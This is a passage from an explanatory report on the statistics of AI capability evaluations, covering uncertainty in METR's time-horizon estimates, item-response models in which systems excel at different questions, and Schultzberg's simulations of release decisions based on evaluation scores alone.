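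Most of the alternatives stayed within METR's published intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. In a January 2026 note for METR, a main contributor to the original time horizon paper writes that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

These changes affect the growth trend because they mostly lower the latest estimates. Suppose horizons doubled every four months for a year and ended at 12 hours. If a correction lowers only the last estimate by 35%, to 7.8 hours, the year contains 2.4 doublings instead of three, and the doubling time becomes five months. A forecast for one year later falls from 96 hours to 41, because it starts from a lower horizon and grows more slowly. The same correction affects the trend less in a longer series. Over three years with the same growth, it would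 raise the doubling time only from 4 months to 4.3.

### Estimates near the longest tasks

METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 in its current suite. This narrowed the intervals around its estimates. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit went from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But at release, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks, and it described the growth trend as somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

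The suite contains no task longer than 30 hours, so the curve beyond that point depends on its assumed shape. Suppose a system succeeds in 70% of runs at tasks of about 12 hours. If the logit of success falls by 0.4 with each doubling of task length, its 50% horizon is 52 hours. If it falls by 0.6, the horizon is 32 hours. Two of Barry's fits for Opus 4.6 imply slopes close to these. If the system instead succeeded in exactly half its runs at 12-hour tasks, its horizon would be 12 hours with either slope.

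In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. If the interval around a 16-hour estimate extends upward by a factor of two, it ends at 32 hours, which is longer than any task in the suite. METR's bootstrap resamples the existing tasks, so it cannot show how a system would perform on longer tasks than the suite contains.

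Longer tasks would help, but they could also reveal another bend in the curve. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the roughly linear relation between difficulty and the logarithm of the time humans take to hold for new tasks.

In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites figures from The Information that put the time horizon of recent systems such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

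These second-hand figures suggest continued rapid growth. The longer tasks provide results where the old suite had none, but estimated human times bring back the noise Barry described. Small differences in doubling time also have a large effect on long forecasts. Over two years, horizons would grow about 100-fold with a doubling time of 3.6 months and 64-fold with one of four months.

A forecast also fails if the future work differs from the benchmark. The November update included tasks that require judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's horizons greatly overestimate what AI systems can do in real research. He points to OpenAI's internal data, in which the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation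 of METR's chart predicts.

This comparison is evidence against using the benchmark trend to forecast AI performance on research work, a problem that no check on METR's own data could reveal. It does not show that METR's estimates are wrong for METR's tasks, because OpenAI's work is a different population of tasks.

### When systems are good at different things

A model with one capability per system assumes that a stronger system is stronger on every task. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, relax this assumption with answers from 1,348 language models to 5,761 questions in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. They add a term to the Rasch model:

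logit(p) = capability − difficulty − distance

The fitted model places every system and every question on a two-dimensional map. A system is more likely to answer a question correctly if the question is near it, so two systems with the same capability can do well on different questions.

Questions with the same correct answer often lay close together on the map. In a group of 250 yes-or-no questions, one system got all 122 questions right where the answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 where it was "No". Another system did exactly the opposite. Their accuracies were 49% and 51%, so a model with a single capability would give them nearly equal estimates. If both systems continued this pattern on a new test where 80% of the correct answers were "Yes", they would score 80% and 20%.

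Luo and colleagues estimated how much each system's total depended on which answers were correct. Two systems that differed by 14 correct answers ranked 344th and 396th when the score included this effect, and 97th and 814th when it didn't. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, but the median system moved 61 places between the two rankings.

Removing estimated label effects does not necessarily make a ranking more accurate. In a separate experiment with 17 systems, Luo and colleagues compared rankings based on answer labels, such as A or B, with a ranking based on the text of the answers. The rank correlation was 0.98 before they removed the estimated label effects and 0.88 afterwards. An evaluator has to decide which abilities the score should measure before choosing which effects to remove.

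The map improved predictions in a test with 100 systems. It lowered the average log loss on held-out answers to 0.332, from 0.354 for a model that already allowed for differences by task and correct answer. All ten splits of the data showed an improvement. But the held-out answers came from systems and questions that were already in the fit, so the test gives little evidence about new ones.

Few agent evaluations have enough data to fit such a map. With four agents and 12 tasks, an evaluator would have to estimate 32 coordinates, as well as the capabilities and difficulties, from only 48 cells. With so little data, the evaluator can instead report results separately for kinds of task chosen in advance. When data from a larger evaluation are available, the evaluator can borrow an estimate of how much systems differ from task to task, such as the one by Hardy and colleagues for HAL.

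### A correct average that leads to bad decisions

An average success rate can be accurate for a group of tasks but wrong for most of the tasks in it. GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third and has mixed results on the rest. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would succeed ten times in a row on about 0.1% of these tasks. If the observed pattern holds, it would do so on at least about a third of them.

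Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, shows how a hidden mixture can make a decision rule fail. In his example, a company wants to release some changes to an AI product without first testing them on users. It has records of how each past change affected an evaluation score and users. An analyst uses these records to estimate how the two effects are related, assuming they follow a joint normal distribution. Under the rule, the company releases a new change if the estimated probability that it fails to help users is at most 10%.

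Schultzberg applied the same rule to simulated data that broke one assumption at a time. Each simulated history contained 200 past changes. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in effects on users explained by the effects on the evaluation.

| Simulated data | True R² | Average estimate | Released changes that fail to help users |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% |
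| Extreme effects are more common | 0.60 | 0.61 | 6% |
| Reported standard errors are 20% too small | 0.60 | 0.34 | 2% |
| Measurement errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 12% |
| Hidden mixture of two kinds of change | 0.33 | 0.34 | 26% |

Understated standard errors made the estimate of R² badly wrong, but they made the rule more cautious. In the hidden mixture, one change in five belonged to a second kind, whose evaluation results were only weakly related to its effects on users. The estimate of R² was almost exactly right in this case, yet 26% of released changes failed to help users. The rule depends on the risk among changes with large evaluation gains, which an average relationship across all changes does not determine.

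If the company knows which kind each change belongs to, it can fit a separate rule for each kind. In another simulation, two known kinds had R² values of 0.72 and 0.02, and pooling them gave 0.27. The pooled rule was supposed to keep the error rate to at most 5%, but its error rate was 10.6% for the kind with an R² of 0.02. A separate rule for that kind sent every change to a user test.

Schultzberg warns that checks on known groups can miss kinds of change that nobody has identified. He proposes testing a random sample of the changes that the rule would otherwise release untested. He simulated a sudden break in the relationship between evaluation gain and benefit to users, after which the benefit shrank as the gain rose beyond 2 percentage points. Testing 40% of the changes that the rule would have released revealed the problem in 96% of simulations, compared with 1.7% when monitoring only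 the changes already going to user tests. A capability evaluator can likewise run a random sample of the tasks that would otherwise be skipped because the fitted model predicts they are too easy or too hard to be worth testing.
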